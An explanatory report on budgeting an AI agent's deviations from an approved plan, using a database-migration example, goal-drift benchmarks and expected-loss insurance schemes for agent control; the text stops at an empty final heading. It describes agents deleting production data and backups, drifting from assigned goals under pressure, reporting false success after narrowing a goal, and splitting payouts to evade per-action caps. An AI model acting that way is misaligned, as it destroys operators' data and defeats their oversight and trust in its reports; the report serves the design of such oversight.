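# Measuring unlike deviations from an approved plan in one common budget unit

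## The problem and three ways to budget for it

People who hand a task to a contractor, an engineering crew or an AI agent usually approve a plan first, which names the steps, the cost and the goal. The work then departs from the plan in ways that have little in common. It costs more than expected, someone skips a step, an action destroys something irreplaceable, or the goal shifts. Most of these departures are tolerable one at a time, but whoever approved the plan needs a rule for when they are too many or too serious for the work to continue without fresh approval. One option is to convert every departure into a single unit, add them up and stop the work when the total passes a limit. Other options are to count each kind of departure separately, or to give one kind priority over all the others.

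A *deviation* is any difference between what the agent does and the plan its operator approved. The *baseline* is the course of events against which the operator measures a deviation. If an agent spends $280 on a task approved at $200, it has deviated by $80 when the baseline is the approved plan, but by the full $280 when the baseline is a world in which the agent does nothing. A *charge* is the amount that one deviation takes from the *budget*, which is the total of charges the operator allows before the work must stop or go back for approval.

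### A database migration with four deviations

Suppose an operator approves a plan for an AI agent, a language model that acts by calling software tools, to move a customer database in 12 steps for $200 of computing. The agent finishes the job, but it spends $80 more than planned, skips one verification check, permanently deletes an old backup, and moves only the active customers' records instead of all the records. The operator compares the agent's work with the approved plan and assigns points to each deviation.

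| Deviation, in order | Charge | Running total | Separate limit for this kind | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $80 more | 2 | 2 | 3 (spending) | no |
| Skips one verification check | 3 | 5 | 2 (steps) | no |
| Deletes the old backup | 10 | 15 | 10 (irreversible effects) | yes |
| Narrows the goal to active customers | 4 | 19 | 5 (goals) | no |

A *scalar budget* sets a single limit on the sum. With a limit of 20, the run passes with one point left. *Separate budgets* give each kind of deviation its own limit and allow no transfers between them. The four limits in the table also sum to 20, but the run fails at the skipped check, which counts for 3 points against a limit of 2. Spending and goals each have one point left, but those points can't be used for the check. *Lexical priority* puts irreversible effects above everything else, so no saving elsewhere can offset one. An operator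 who applies it as a *veto*, a limit of zero on such effects, stops the run at the deletion.

The separate budgets and the veto both reject the run, but for different reasons. The deletion is by far the largest charge, yet it exactly meets its own limit of 10. In the table's order, separate budgets would have saved the backup only by luck, because they would have halted the run one deviation earlier. If the agent had deleted the backup first, separate budgets would have allowed the deletion.

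The points are invented, and the rest of this report is about whether anyone could justify such numbers. They also implicitly put a dollar value on every deviation. If $80 of overspending counts as 2 points, a point is worth $40, so the skipped check is equivalent to $120 of overspending, the narrowed goal to $160 and the lost backup to $400. If that rate is constant, the limit of 20 points would also let an agent with no other deviations spend $1,000 on a $200 task.

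In April 2026 Jer Crane, founder of the software company PocketOS, described how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours. A single call to the hosting provider caused the whole loss, so a running total could not have risen gradually and given a warning. Only a high charge set before the call, or a veto, would have caught it.

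### Why keep a running total

An operator could do without totals and cap each step instead. In the example a cap of 10 points per step would pass all four deviations, and over 12 steps it would tolerate up to 120 points. Steps that each pass a local check can add up to a large departure. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, gives the case of fifty purchasing agents that react to the same price alert: each order clears its own cap, and together the orders exceed what the owner can afford to lose. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, make the same complaint about guardrails that inspect an agent's steps one by one. They keep a shared budget and subtract from it as the work proceeds:

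remaining budget after step *t* = *B* − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ)

Here *B* is the budget and each *c* is the amount deducted from it for one step. An early deviation that uses much of the budget leaves less for later ones.

Budgeting is ordinary bookkeeping when every charge is in the same unit from the start. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment in which AI agents do research on improving other models, charges each call to its services according to the resources the call uses. When the balance reaches zero, the agent can do nothing more that incurs a charge, and any training run in progress stops. Training runs and data generation draw on the same account, so nobody has to convert one into the other. The database migration has no such account, so someone must convert a skipped check into the same unit as dollars.

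### Numbers that can be added

The scalar budget, written out, has two parts. Each charge is an amount in the deviation's own terms (dollars, checks, lost records) multiplied by an *exchange rate* into the common unit, and the sum of the charges must stay within the limit:

c = w × q, and c₁ + c₂ + … + cₜ ≤ *B* after every step *t*

where *q* is the amount and *w* the exchange rate for that kind of deviation.

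Many organisations have no amounts to put into this formula, only ranks such as low, medium and high. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) defines an *ordinal scale* as one that fixes only the order of things, so any renumbering that preserves the order is equally valid. Ranks can't be added meaningfully, because renumbering them can change which of two sums is larger. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists several numberings for five ranks from very low to very high, including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose a reviewer rates the deleted backup very high, the overspend very low, and both the skipped check and the narrowed goal high. Under the first numbering, the backup and the overspend total 6, and the other two deviations total 8. Under the second, the totals are 17 and 16, so the choice of numbering determines which pair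 counts as the larger departure from the plan.

Ranks can also mislead when the true quantities are known. Krisper retells an example from Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) about two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the small leak is rated a medium risk because its severity counts as negligible, while the large one is rated high. Over a week, the "medium" leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel, more than five times as much as the "high" one.

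A running total needs what Stevens called a *ratio scale*, such as length or weight, on which zero means none of the thing and a 4 is twice a 2. The only change such a scale permits is multiplication by a constant, as from inches to centimetres. This multiplies the total and the limit by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether a run is within budget. Temperature in Celsius has equal intervals but an arbitrary zero. If charges were like that, anyone could add a constant *b* to each of them, and the total for *n* deviations would rise by *n* × *b*. Moving the zero could then push the total for a run with many small deviations above the total for a run with one large deviation.

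Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object that users of Stevens's scheme ignore long-standing criticisms of it and later work in data analysis. Stevens himself conceded that averaging ranks often leads to fruitful results. That concession is reasonable for a researcher exploring data, who can look again if a pattern turns out to be spurious, but it helps much less with a limit that determines whether a run halts or continues.

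The distinction matters for current designs. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes that military AI agents carry an irreversibility budget. Every tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible). The agent adds up the scores and must pause for human approval when the sum reaches a limit set by its commander. A score of 0 does mean no irreversibility. But adding the scores also assumes that two actions scored 0.5 are together as bad as one scored 1, and classifying actions by degree of reversibility does not establish that. Ten database edits scored 0.5 would add up to the same total as five weapons releases scored 1, though the harm may be very different.

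Measuring each deviation on a ratio scale is also not enough to combine different kinds of deviation. Dollars and lost records both have a true zero, but $80 and 300 lost records cannot be added without an exchange rate. Mohammadi leaves the form of a charge open. It may be a single figure where everything is financial, or a list of figures where money, data loss and legal exposure have no common unit.

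### Separate limits

Separate budgets keep the list. For every kind of deviation *d*,

S(d) ≤ B(d)

where S(d) is the sum of charges of that kind so far and B(d) is its limit. Each limit can stay in its own unit. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, test whether language models can foresee their own spending, and their simulated warehouse has three such limits, in dollars, in weeks and in item-weeks of storage space. The agent must respect all of them at once, and no one needs to decide how many dollars a week is worth. Likewise the operator of the database migration could write the limits as $120 of extra spending and no skipped checks, and the points would disappear. Points were only necessary to say that the four limits sum to 20.

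If the four limits do sum to 20, any run that passes all of them also passes the scalar limit, but a run can pass the scalar limit and still fail one of the four. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) describes a method for certifying chains of language models that handle queries in stages, with a risk limit for each stage and another for the whole chain. In one trial, the summed risk was 0.18 against an overall limit of 0.25, but the third stage measured 0.0312 against its own limit of 0.0307, so the chain failed certification. As with the skipped check, the chain failed because of one small limit, which it exceeded by about 2% while more than a quarter of its overall allowance was unused. Whether this strictness is justified or wasteful depends on why the small limit was set.

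### Lexical priority as a ranking and as a veto

Lexical priority takes its name from the way a dictionary orders words: the first letter decides, and later letters count only to break ties. Let R(x) be the irreversible effects of a plan *x*, and C(x) the total of its other charges. Then

plan *x* ranks above plan *y* if R(x) < R(y), or if R(x) = R(y) and C(x) < C(y)

This does away with the exchange rate between irreversible effects and the rest. It does not do away with the others, since C(x) still adds spending, skipped steps and changed goals. A veto looks similar but has a different form:

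plan *x* is permissible only if R(x) = 0 and C(x) ≤ *B*

The ranking compares plans and always has a best one to offer. The veto forbids plans, and it may forbid them all.

The lexical ranking and the veto often agree. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, illustrate this with an agent that must reach a target on a map with an unsafe region in the way. A scalar rule, which adds a penalty for risk to the length of the path, sends the agent on a short cut through the region. The ranking sends it around, and so does a veto in the form of a hard limit of zero on risk. The two agree here because a safe path exists. If every method of moving the database permanently overwrote something, the veto would leave the agent with no permitted method, whereas under the ranking it would choose the method that overwrites least. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic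 Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, count it as an advantage of the ranking that a designer can use it without knowing beforehand how much safety is attainable in the environment.

Moral philosophers draw the same distinction. Notes from Pomona College on the philosopher Robert Nozick discuss a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. If rights were goals, and the aim were to minimise innocent deaths, he ought to do it. Nozick treats rights as *side constraints*, which forbid the act whatever it would prevent. Suppose the agent could keep a faulty script from deleting two backups by deleting one itself. It should do so under a ranking that counts all lost backups, but not under a veto on its own deletions.

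The running example applies lexical priority as a veto because a program that supervises a run receives one proposed action at a time and usually has no rival plans to compare. An operator choosing between drafts before the run could instead use lexical priority to rank them. Any draft that keeps the backup would then rank above any that doesn't, even if it costs $10,000 more and skips every check.

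### Where the designs part

The three designs differ on four questions. One is whether anyone can justify the exchange rates, because the scalar verdict depends on them. If the deletion counted as 12 units instead of the 10 in the table, the total would be 21 and the run would stop.

*Pooling* replaces several limits with one limit on their sum. An unused point of spending can then cover a skipped check, which spares the operator needless halts. But a good average can also hide a serious failure. In one test in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a pooled limit of 10% held violations across all the fields of an agent's tool calls to 2.9%, but let through every violation in the fields that attackers had targeted.

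Charges also may not add up across steps. The skipped check might have revealed records lost in the move, and the deleted backup might have held the only other copy. The two deviations together would then warrant a charge far above 13 points.

The last question is whether lexical priority still works when probabilities are small. It gives a clear answer when a deletion is certain, but nearly every step carries some tiny chance of an irreversible effect. If any difference in that chance outweighs everything else, the operator must accept any other loss, however large, to reduce it from one in a million to one in two million.

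## Measuring each kind of deviation in its own terms

Each deviation in the database migration must be measured before an exchange rate can convert it to the common budget unit. The extra spending is already measured in dollars, at $80. The skipped check, the deleted backup and the narrowed goal still need methods of measurement, and researchers in business process analysis, automated planning, insurance and AI safety have built several for their own purposes.

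### Money, time and tokens

Dollars, hours and tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) all lie on ratio scales, and a meter or an invoice records them. Deciding which of them to watch is harder. Lin and colleagues separate an agent's *internal budget*, the computing its reasoning uses, from its *external budget*, the money, time and storage space its actions commit in the world. The two do not always rise together. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which the agent made only two changes outside itself, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. The action count and running time would have been the same if the message had gone to the right person.

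High spending can also be a symptom of another problem. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the migration's extra $80 might mean that the job was bigger than expected or that the agent kept retrying a broken command.

A spending limit would be more useful if the agent could warn early that it would exceed the limit. Lin and colleagues tested whether five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) could do this on a box-pushing puzzle, search questions, software repairs and the simulated warehouse. Each model first did the task with no budget limit while the researchers logged every turn. They then replayed the log up to each turn and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or declare that it could not finish within the budget. Because the run was already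 over, the researchers could compare every forecast with what the agent went on to use.

The forecasts were poor. On runs that ended in success, Gemini did best, with ranges that contained the true figure 50.2% of the time in the warehouse task. Qwen's ranges for the search questions never contained it. All twenty pairings of model and task underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. On runs that failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and mostly began predicting failure only in the last fifth of the run. Being better at a task didn't help much with forecasting. Opus answered the most search questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true figure 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet.

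Developers have since released stronger models, so the exact figures will have dated. Even these weak forecasts had some use. Stopping a run when the model first declared failure saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For warehouse costs, a straight-line projection from spending so far was often about as accurate as the model. An operator should still enforce a spending limit with a meter and treat the agent's forecast as an extra warning.

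### Skipped, added and reordered steps

Process mining uses software to compare what a company's staff did with what the procedure prescribed. It works from an event log, a time-ordered list of the steps someone took. *Conformance checking using cost-based fitness analysis* (2011) introduced a way to replay a log against a model of the procedure and report which activities people skipped or inserted. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, set out the method now known as *alignment*, which pairs the steps in the log with the steps in the plan, in order. A planned step with no partner in the log is a skip, and a logged step with no partner in the plan is an insertion. The standard cost function assigns 0 to each matching pair and 1 to each skip or insertion, and the algorithm looks for the pairing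 with the lowest total.

Suppose the migration plan's last five steps are the ones below, and the agent carried out the first seven as planned.

| Approved plan | Agent's log | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 7 | The same seven steps | 0 |
| 8. Export the records | Exports the records | 0 |
| 9. Check the export | – | 1 |
| 10. Create the new tables | Creates the new tables | 0 |
| – | Deletes the old backup | 1 |
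| 11. Copy the records | Copies the records | 0 |
| 12. Send a welcome message | Sends a welcome message | 0 |

The total is 2, and no pairing gives a lower one. The plan and the log both have 12 steps, so every skip requires an insertion, and only identical lists would give a total of 0. Van der Aalst and colleagues also convert the total into a *fitness* score between 0 and 1 by dividing it by the worst possible total and subtracting the result from 1. In the worst case nothing matches, which means 12 skips and 12 insertions, so the fitness of this run is 1 − 2/24, or about 0.92. That is a high score for a run that destroyed a backup. In their own example, only 455 of 1,391 reimbursement cases follow the procedure exactly, but the fitness is 0.8 because even the cases that deviate share most of their steps with the procedure.

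Two of the four deviations don't appear in the table. The log lists "copies the records" whether the agent copies all of them or only those of active customers, and it doesn't list the price. A more detailed log could include both, but then someone has to decide how much two steps can differ in records or dollars and still match.

Counting each mismatch as 1 also ignores its importance. If the agent had skipped the welcome message instead of the safety check on the export, the total would still be 2. An agent whose only deviation was sending the welcome message just before copying the records would also score 2, because the reordering counts as one insertion and one skip. As a count of mismatches, the score is on a ratio scale, but an operator who deducts it from a budget is assuming that every mismatch matters equally.

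Van der Aalst and colleagues point out that skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check. They also allow partial matches. In the reimbursement procedure, substituting a casual examination for a thorough one could cost 0.8, since the two are partly interchangeable. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) notes that some cost functions mark certain steps as milestones and attach an excessive penalty to omitting them, which comes close to a veto. All of these weights are exchange rates between steps, and analysts usually set them by hand.

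The weights also determine which step is identified as the deviation. For the agent that sent the welcome message too early, one pairing matches the copying and treats the message as out of place, while another does the reverse. With a weight of 1 per mismatch, the two tie. If a mismatched copy has a weight of 10 and a mismatched message a weight of 1, the first pairing totals 2 and the second 20, so the algorithm identifies the message as the deviation. An operator therefore can't use alignment to get a neutral account of what went wrong and then choose the weights afterwards.

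Finding the pairing with the smallest total deviation is easy for a fixed list of 12 steps but harder when a plan contains choices and parallel branches. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete even for some quite basic classes of such plans, so no known method solves every case quickly. A supervisor that must rule on each action within seconds may therefore need to use an approximation.

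### Distance between plans and between outcomes

Researchers in automated planning needed a similar measure for a different reason. When a robot meets an unexpected wall, its planner can repair the old plan or start from scratch, and people who have already checked the old plan prefer a new one that resembles it. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, compared the two strategies by how well they preserve the original plan. Their distance is

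distance = (actions only in the old plan) + (actions only in the new plan)

with repeated actions counted separately. For the migration it is again 2, one for the check and one for the deletion.

This distance ignores order. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, give the example of a plan that does A and then B, which is at distance zero from one that does B and then A. If A is "check the export" and B is "delete the backup", the distance misses a serious deviation. They fix this by finding the longest sequence of actions that both plans contain in the same order and counting the actions outside it. For a plan without branches, this count equals the standard alignment cost.

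Patrón and Birch then add a comparison of outcomes. They describe the situation at the end of each plan as a list of facts that are true or false, count the facts that differ, and combine this count with the difference in actions using a weight. They suggest one half as the logical default but add that the weight will depend on the environment, so anyone using the formula still has to justify how much actions count relative to outcomes.

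*Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) counts the facts that differ between the start of the work and the end, rather than comparing the work with a plan. In one example, a truck can deliver two packages by either of two equally long routes. Each package that moves changes two facts, because it is no longer in the old place and is now in the new one. The route that returns the truck to its starting point scores 4, and the route that leaves it elsewhere scores 6. Even flawless work scores above zero, because the packages had to move. To measure deviation, an operator would have to subtract the changes that the plan called for.

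Their paper also shows that a running total can overcount changes. One version of their method compares the start with the end, and another adds up changes action by action, which makes the search for a plan faster. In a two-action example, 3 facts had changed by the end, but the sum over actions was 5, because the plan removed one fact and then restored it, and both actions deleted another. A total that never falls still includes changes that the agent has already reversed.

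### The time and cost of undoing an effect

Counting changed facts also doesn't measure how hard it would be to change them back. A missing backup and a leftover temporary file each count as one fact. The natural measure of this difficulty is *undo cost*, the time and money needed to restore the earlier state. Suppose the hosting provider keeps deleted backups for a month and restores one within two days for $50. The undo cost is then two days and $50, both on ratio scales. If no other copy exists, no amount of time or money will restore the backup. One could call the undo cost infinite, but then any sum that includes it would exceed any limit. Undo cost therefore doesn't work for irreversible effects, which are the ones that worry operators most.

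A coarser method sorts effects into three classes. An effect is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state, as with the renamed account. It is *compensatable* if nobody can restore that state but a further action can make up for the effect, as when the agent sends a correction after messaging the wrong person. It is *final* if neither is possible. The classes are only ranked, so numbering them 0, 0.5 and 1 would give totals with the same flaw as the irreversibility scores in *The Controllability Trap*. An effect's class also depends on how much time the operator allows for recovery. The deletion that takes two days to restore counts as irreversible if the operator allows one day, but not if the operator allows a week.

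Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to write these limits into a contract. The paper is about insuring AI agents one action at a time, so it has to define which actions need a price. An action *bears side effects* if it meets two conditions:

- Compared with doing nothing, it changes some part of the outside world that the contract lists, such as financial ledgers, databases, messages to third parties or security permissions.
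- The agent alone cannot reverse the change freely and at once, within limits of time and cost that the contract specifies.

Chen's examples include payments, sent emails and database writes. Reasoning and generating tokens don't count, so the distinction is roughly the same as the one between external and internal budgets.

Under Chen's definition, the deletion in the migration has side effects. Copying the records may also have them, even though the plan called for it, because the definition compares each action with doing nothing. Skipping the check has none, since it changes nothing on the contract's list. The definition is good for picking out actions that deserve scrutiny before they happen, but it doesn't measure deviation from a plan, and it would miss an agent that did harm by omitting things.

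The definition also gives only a yes or a no. To get an amount, Chen measures, in terms of loss, how the action differs from a *safe default*, a less committing version of the same step. For deleting a database table, the safe default is to log the proposed change without carrying it out. The contract fixes the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it afterwards would pick whichever made the loss look smallest. Some impact measures instead score which situations the agent could still reach or how well it could still pursue other goals, which also avoids measuring how hard an action is to undo.

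### Scores for a changed goal

The fourth deviation is the hardest to quantify. AI safety researchers call an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal *goal drift*, and since 2025 they have published several ways to score it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. News articles and emails from colleagues then pushed for the other goal, without ever ordering the agent to switch. The score for drift through actions is

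drift = (share of money in suitable stocks without pressure) − (share with pressure)

and it is 0 if the difference is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its money in suitable stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure scores 0.2. The baseline is the agent's own behaviour, so an agent that gets 20% wrong in both cases has no drift at all. A separate score for drift through inaction measures the unsuitable stocks that the agent should have sold and kept.

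All four models tested drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the agents to ignore the competing goal lowered the scores significantly. In other runs, where the agents had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to their main one, scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action, which matters for any budget that counts only what an agent does.

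*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the fund experiment with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of them drifted over 30 steps of pressure, though the older GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, did. But when a newer model took over a fund from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, it often continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. An operator who hands a half-finished job to a new agent therefore can't assume that it will stay on course just because it has resisted pressure before.

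They also changed the formula:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in suitable stocks − money in unsuitable stocks) / total budget

This changes which deviations count as equal. Suppose one agent puts 80% of its budget into suitable stocks and 20% into unsuitable ones, while another puts 60% into suitable stocks and leaves 40% as cash. As the formula is written, both score 0.2, so an idle dollar counts half as much as a misused one. Under the 2025 formula, with a baseline in which the agent invests everything suitably, the first agent scores 0.2 and the second 0.4. Even within a single kind of deviation, measured entirely in dollars, the researchers had to choose how much an idle dollar counts relative to a misused one.

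The two formulas also treat time differently. The 2025 score accumulates over the whole test, while the 2026 score measures the current portfolio, so it returns to zero if an agent strays and then corrects itself. Menon and colleagues chose this to let models recover. It makes sense for judging whether an agent is on course, but a budget based on it would restore the amount deducted for a detour even if the detour had lost money.

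Other tasks need other units. In a simulated emergency room, Menon and colleagues told agents to rank patients by a given rule and measured the share of pairs in the wrong order. Four patients form six pairs, so one wrong pair gives a score of about 0.17. That score can't be meaningfully compared with 17% of a fund's money, though both measures run from 0 to 1.

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had agents write code for 12 requests in a row under one standing instruction, and scored each request 1 if the agent violated the instruction and 0 if it complied. GPT-5 mini was told to favour speed over repeated security checks, but was given code with arguments for security in its comments. Its violation rate reached 100% by the ninth request. There was little drift from security towards speed. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from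 an instruction to anonymise users' data. An extra security check and an export of personal data each score 1, but few operators would want to deduct the same amount from the budget for both.

*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem closest to the migration's narrowed goal. It asks agents to complete a set number of items and uses a separate program to verify how many distinct, valid ones they deliver. In some settings the standard agents completed no tasks, while agents with a tool that tracked the remaining work succeeded 25% to 50% of the time. If the agent migrates only the 60,000 active customers out of 100,000, the shortfall is 40%, which is a valid ratio measure. However, the shortfall would be the same if the agent had crashed or run out of money after 60,000 customers, and only deciding that inactive customers don't matter is a change of goal.

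Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tries to separate such cases by comparing each action with a reference plan. Taking the planned action but hitting the wrong target counts as one kind of drift, while an agent that neither takes the planned action nor reaches the planned target has abandoned the plan. Removing the program that stored the agent's plan raised the rate of abandonment from 0 to 100%, while target errors stayed at zero. The evidence is thin, because the study used one game with three runs per condition, and no agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs. The design is more instructive than the result. An agent without a stored plan has nothing to deviate from, so to score it, Arjmandi's software kept compiling the plan that the full system would have followed, without showing it to the agent.

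### Why a changed goal is a different kind of deviation

A changed goal alters what the remaining steps are supposed to achieve, which an overspend, a skipped check or even the lost backup does not. Once the migration agent's goal is to move only active customers, it may compare the new database with a list of active customers, find no discrepancy and report success. Every later step is correct by the agent's own standard, but by the approved standard the comparison used the wrong list, the report is false, and shutting down the old database would be a disaster.

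The charge therefore depends on which standard the operator applies after the change. The running example charges 4 points for the narrowed goal as a single event. If the operator keeps measuring against the approved plan, the false report and the wrong comparison are further deviations and need their own charges. If the supervising software measures against the agent's current description of the task, neither is charged, and the agent can make any number of later departures after one small early charge. Overspending has no comparable effect, because going $80 over budget doesn't change how later spending is measured.

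Some changes of goal are also correct. Fox and colleagues note that a plan may need replacing because the goals have changed, and in that case staying close to the old plan is a mistake. Menon and colleagues saw agents make this mistake when they had to switch from cutting emissions to making profits. Many invested new money according to the new goal but failed to sell the stocks they had bought for the old one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that testers have no agreed criterion for telling acceptable adaptation, such as reordering priorities after new intelligence, from drift, such as pursuing a wrong reading of orders.

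The operator's approval can sometimes settle these cases when measurement can't. If the operator approves the narrower migration, it becomes the new baseline and later steps are measured against it. If nobody has approved it, the original goal remains the baseline, and the supervising software needs a copy of that goal that the agent cannot edit.

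## One budget in units of expected loss

The four deviations in the database migration are $80 of extra spending, one missing check, a backup that nobody can restore, and 40,000 customers left in the old database. A scalar budget needs a common unit for them, usually *expected loss*, which is the money a deviation might cost multiplied by the probability that it does. The estimates below are illustrative, and at $40 a point they reproduce the charges in the report's first table.

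| Deviation | Possible loss | Probability | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends $80 more | The money is gone | 100% | $80 | $80 |
| Skips one check | Staff must repair a faulty export | 3% | $4,000 | $120 |
| Deletes the old backup | Someone needs the backup | 2% | $20,000 | $400 |
| Narrows the goal | Someone must move the other customers later | 100% | $160 | $160 |

The total is $760 against a limit of $800, so the run still passes, but the operator can now test the charges against evidence. If company records show that 6% of unchecked exports are faulty, the charge for the skipped check should be $240, which raises the total to $880, and the run fails. The charge in the last row would be far higher without the assumption that someone notices the missing customers before shutting down the old database.

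Insurers set premiums in much the same way. The formula in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, multiplies the severity of a loss by its probability and by the exposure, then adjusts for the system, the sector and the insurer's profit. Performance tests would supply rough probabilities, and red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, would help find the upper limit of severity.

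Expected losses can also be summed to get the expected total, even if failures tend to happen together, as Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *CASEL*, a study of when to check an agent's actions. But each estimate has to allow for failures that increase the loss from other failures, as the skipped check and the deleted backup can, and the estimates in the table don't.

### The case for a single total

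The usual way around a limit on individual actions is to divide a large item into small ones, and a single total removes the advantage of doing so. Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tested this with software that prices an AI agent's actions before they happen. One version had a cap on single payments and charged nothing below it. It charged 675 units for a $500 refund and blocked it, because the budget was 500 units, but it let through ten $50 coupons for free. Chen's remedy is to charge for the cumulative amount *E* paid out on one account:

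total charge = 1.5 × (E − 50), or 0 if E is below 50

The first coupon still uses none of the budget, but each of the other nine now uses 75 units, so the ten together use 675, the same as the refund. In a companion paper, Chen proves that if a charge depends only on the cumulative amount, splitting that amount into steps doesn't change the total. Each step adds the new total charge minus the old one, so the intermediate terms cancel and the sum depends only on the starting and final amounts.

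Equal budget charges are not quite enough, because with 500 units available, seven of the ten coupons would still go through. Chen therefore also has the software calculate the charge for the whole bundle before paying out any part of it. The proof applies only within one account. If someone divides a payment among several customers, sessions or companies, the operator needs rules for recognising the pieces as one payment.

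A running total also shows how much of the budget is left. Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler, of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, compare the remaining budget to free memory in a computer, where the operating system slows programs down as memory runs out. Their software would grow stricter as the remaining budget shrinks, by cancelling stale reservations, grouping requests for approval and, in the extreme, freezing all outside actions. A monetary limit may also encourage people to delegate more. Fortune (2026) reported on work by a team at T54, which argued that users who cannot bound their potential losses will give agents only low-risk tasks.

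The third advantage is that a common unit lets the operator compare safeguards. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) states that a safeguard is worth having when it reduces expected loss by more than it costs. A $5 check that removes $120 of expected loss easily meets this standard, while having a second person review every welcome message for $50 probably doesn't.

Zhang and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation with 20 batches of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions per run. They compared rules for deciding which actions to verify, try out in an isolated copy or send to a human, giving each rule the same amount of computing. When the rule ranked actions by probability of failure alone, 14.75% of runs had a seriously harmful effect. Ranking by probability times consequence reduced this to 5.82%. The method the paper is named after also considers the resources each safeguard uses,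 and it reached 7.02% with about 30% fewer requests for human approval.

But when Zhang and colleagues added a running budget to their method, the share of harmful runs rose from 7.02% to 11.82% with the same amount of computing. Early actions filled the budget, and the software then used its checks on late actions that carried little risk. In this simulation, expected loss was a good guide to which actions to check, and adding a running total made the choice worse. That weakens the third argument for a single total, but not the argument about splitting, because nobody in the simulation divided a large action into small ones. The researchers also assumed how well each safeguard works instead of measuring it.

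### Charging the loss that remains after recovery

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler develop a scalar budget in more detail than most, for companies that run many agents at once. The amount deducted from the budget is the *residual loss*, which is what the company still loses after using every refund, repair or cancellation available within a set period. A cancelled draft order leaves no loss. A completed order may be partly refundable, and a signed long-term contract may leave nearly its whole value at risk.

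*Revisable by Design* (2026) works out the cost of changing an agent's instructions halfway through a task, using classes much like the reversible, compensatable and final effects described earlier. Residual loss, unlike undo cost, is finite even for final effects. For example, the company might estimate that it would lose $20,000 if it needed the deleted backup.

Nobody knows in advance how much of an order's value the company will recover, so the software charges for a bad outcome instead of an average one. In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average and loses 25%. In the worst 5% of cases it loses more than 52%, and this 95th percentile is the price:

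charge = 0.52 × value of the order

A $15,000 order has an expected loss of $3,750 but uses $7,800 of the budget. The extra $4,050 is a safety margin that comes from basing the charge on a percentile instead of the average, although percentiles, unlike averages, can't strictly be added together.

The agent doesn't decide how much of the budget each action uses. A registry outside its control identifies the type of each action from the tool that the agent calls, the form of the request and, later, the receipt. If the registry can't identify an action's type, the software deducts the largest amount for any type that fits.

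### Three ledgers and a reservation

Every order counts against three budgets: one for the agent, one for the workflow (the job that the agent is part of) and one for the tenant (the organisation that owns the agents). The software handles an order in these steps:

1. The agent proposes an order, and the pricing service returns its charge.
2. The software adds the charge to what each of the three ledgers has already reserved or spent.
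3. If any of the three sums is above its limit, the software refuses the order and changes nothing.
4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three ledgers, and the order goes out.
5. When the order is complete, the reservation becomes spending. If the agent cancels the order, or the supplier refunds it, the software releases the charge.

Suppose the tenant's limit is $250,000 and its ledger stands at $246,000. The software refuses a $15,000 order, even if the agent and its workflow are well under their own limits, because the charge of $7,800 would take the tenant's total to $253,800.

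The software checks the remaining budget and reserves the charge in a single operation, so two agents can't both claim the last $4,000. If a human manager approves an order that exceeds the remaining budget, the charge goes to a separate account for approved exceptions. The ordinary limit stays the same, and the records show which risks a person accepted.

### Fifty purchasing agents

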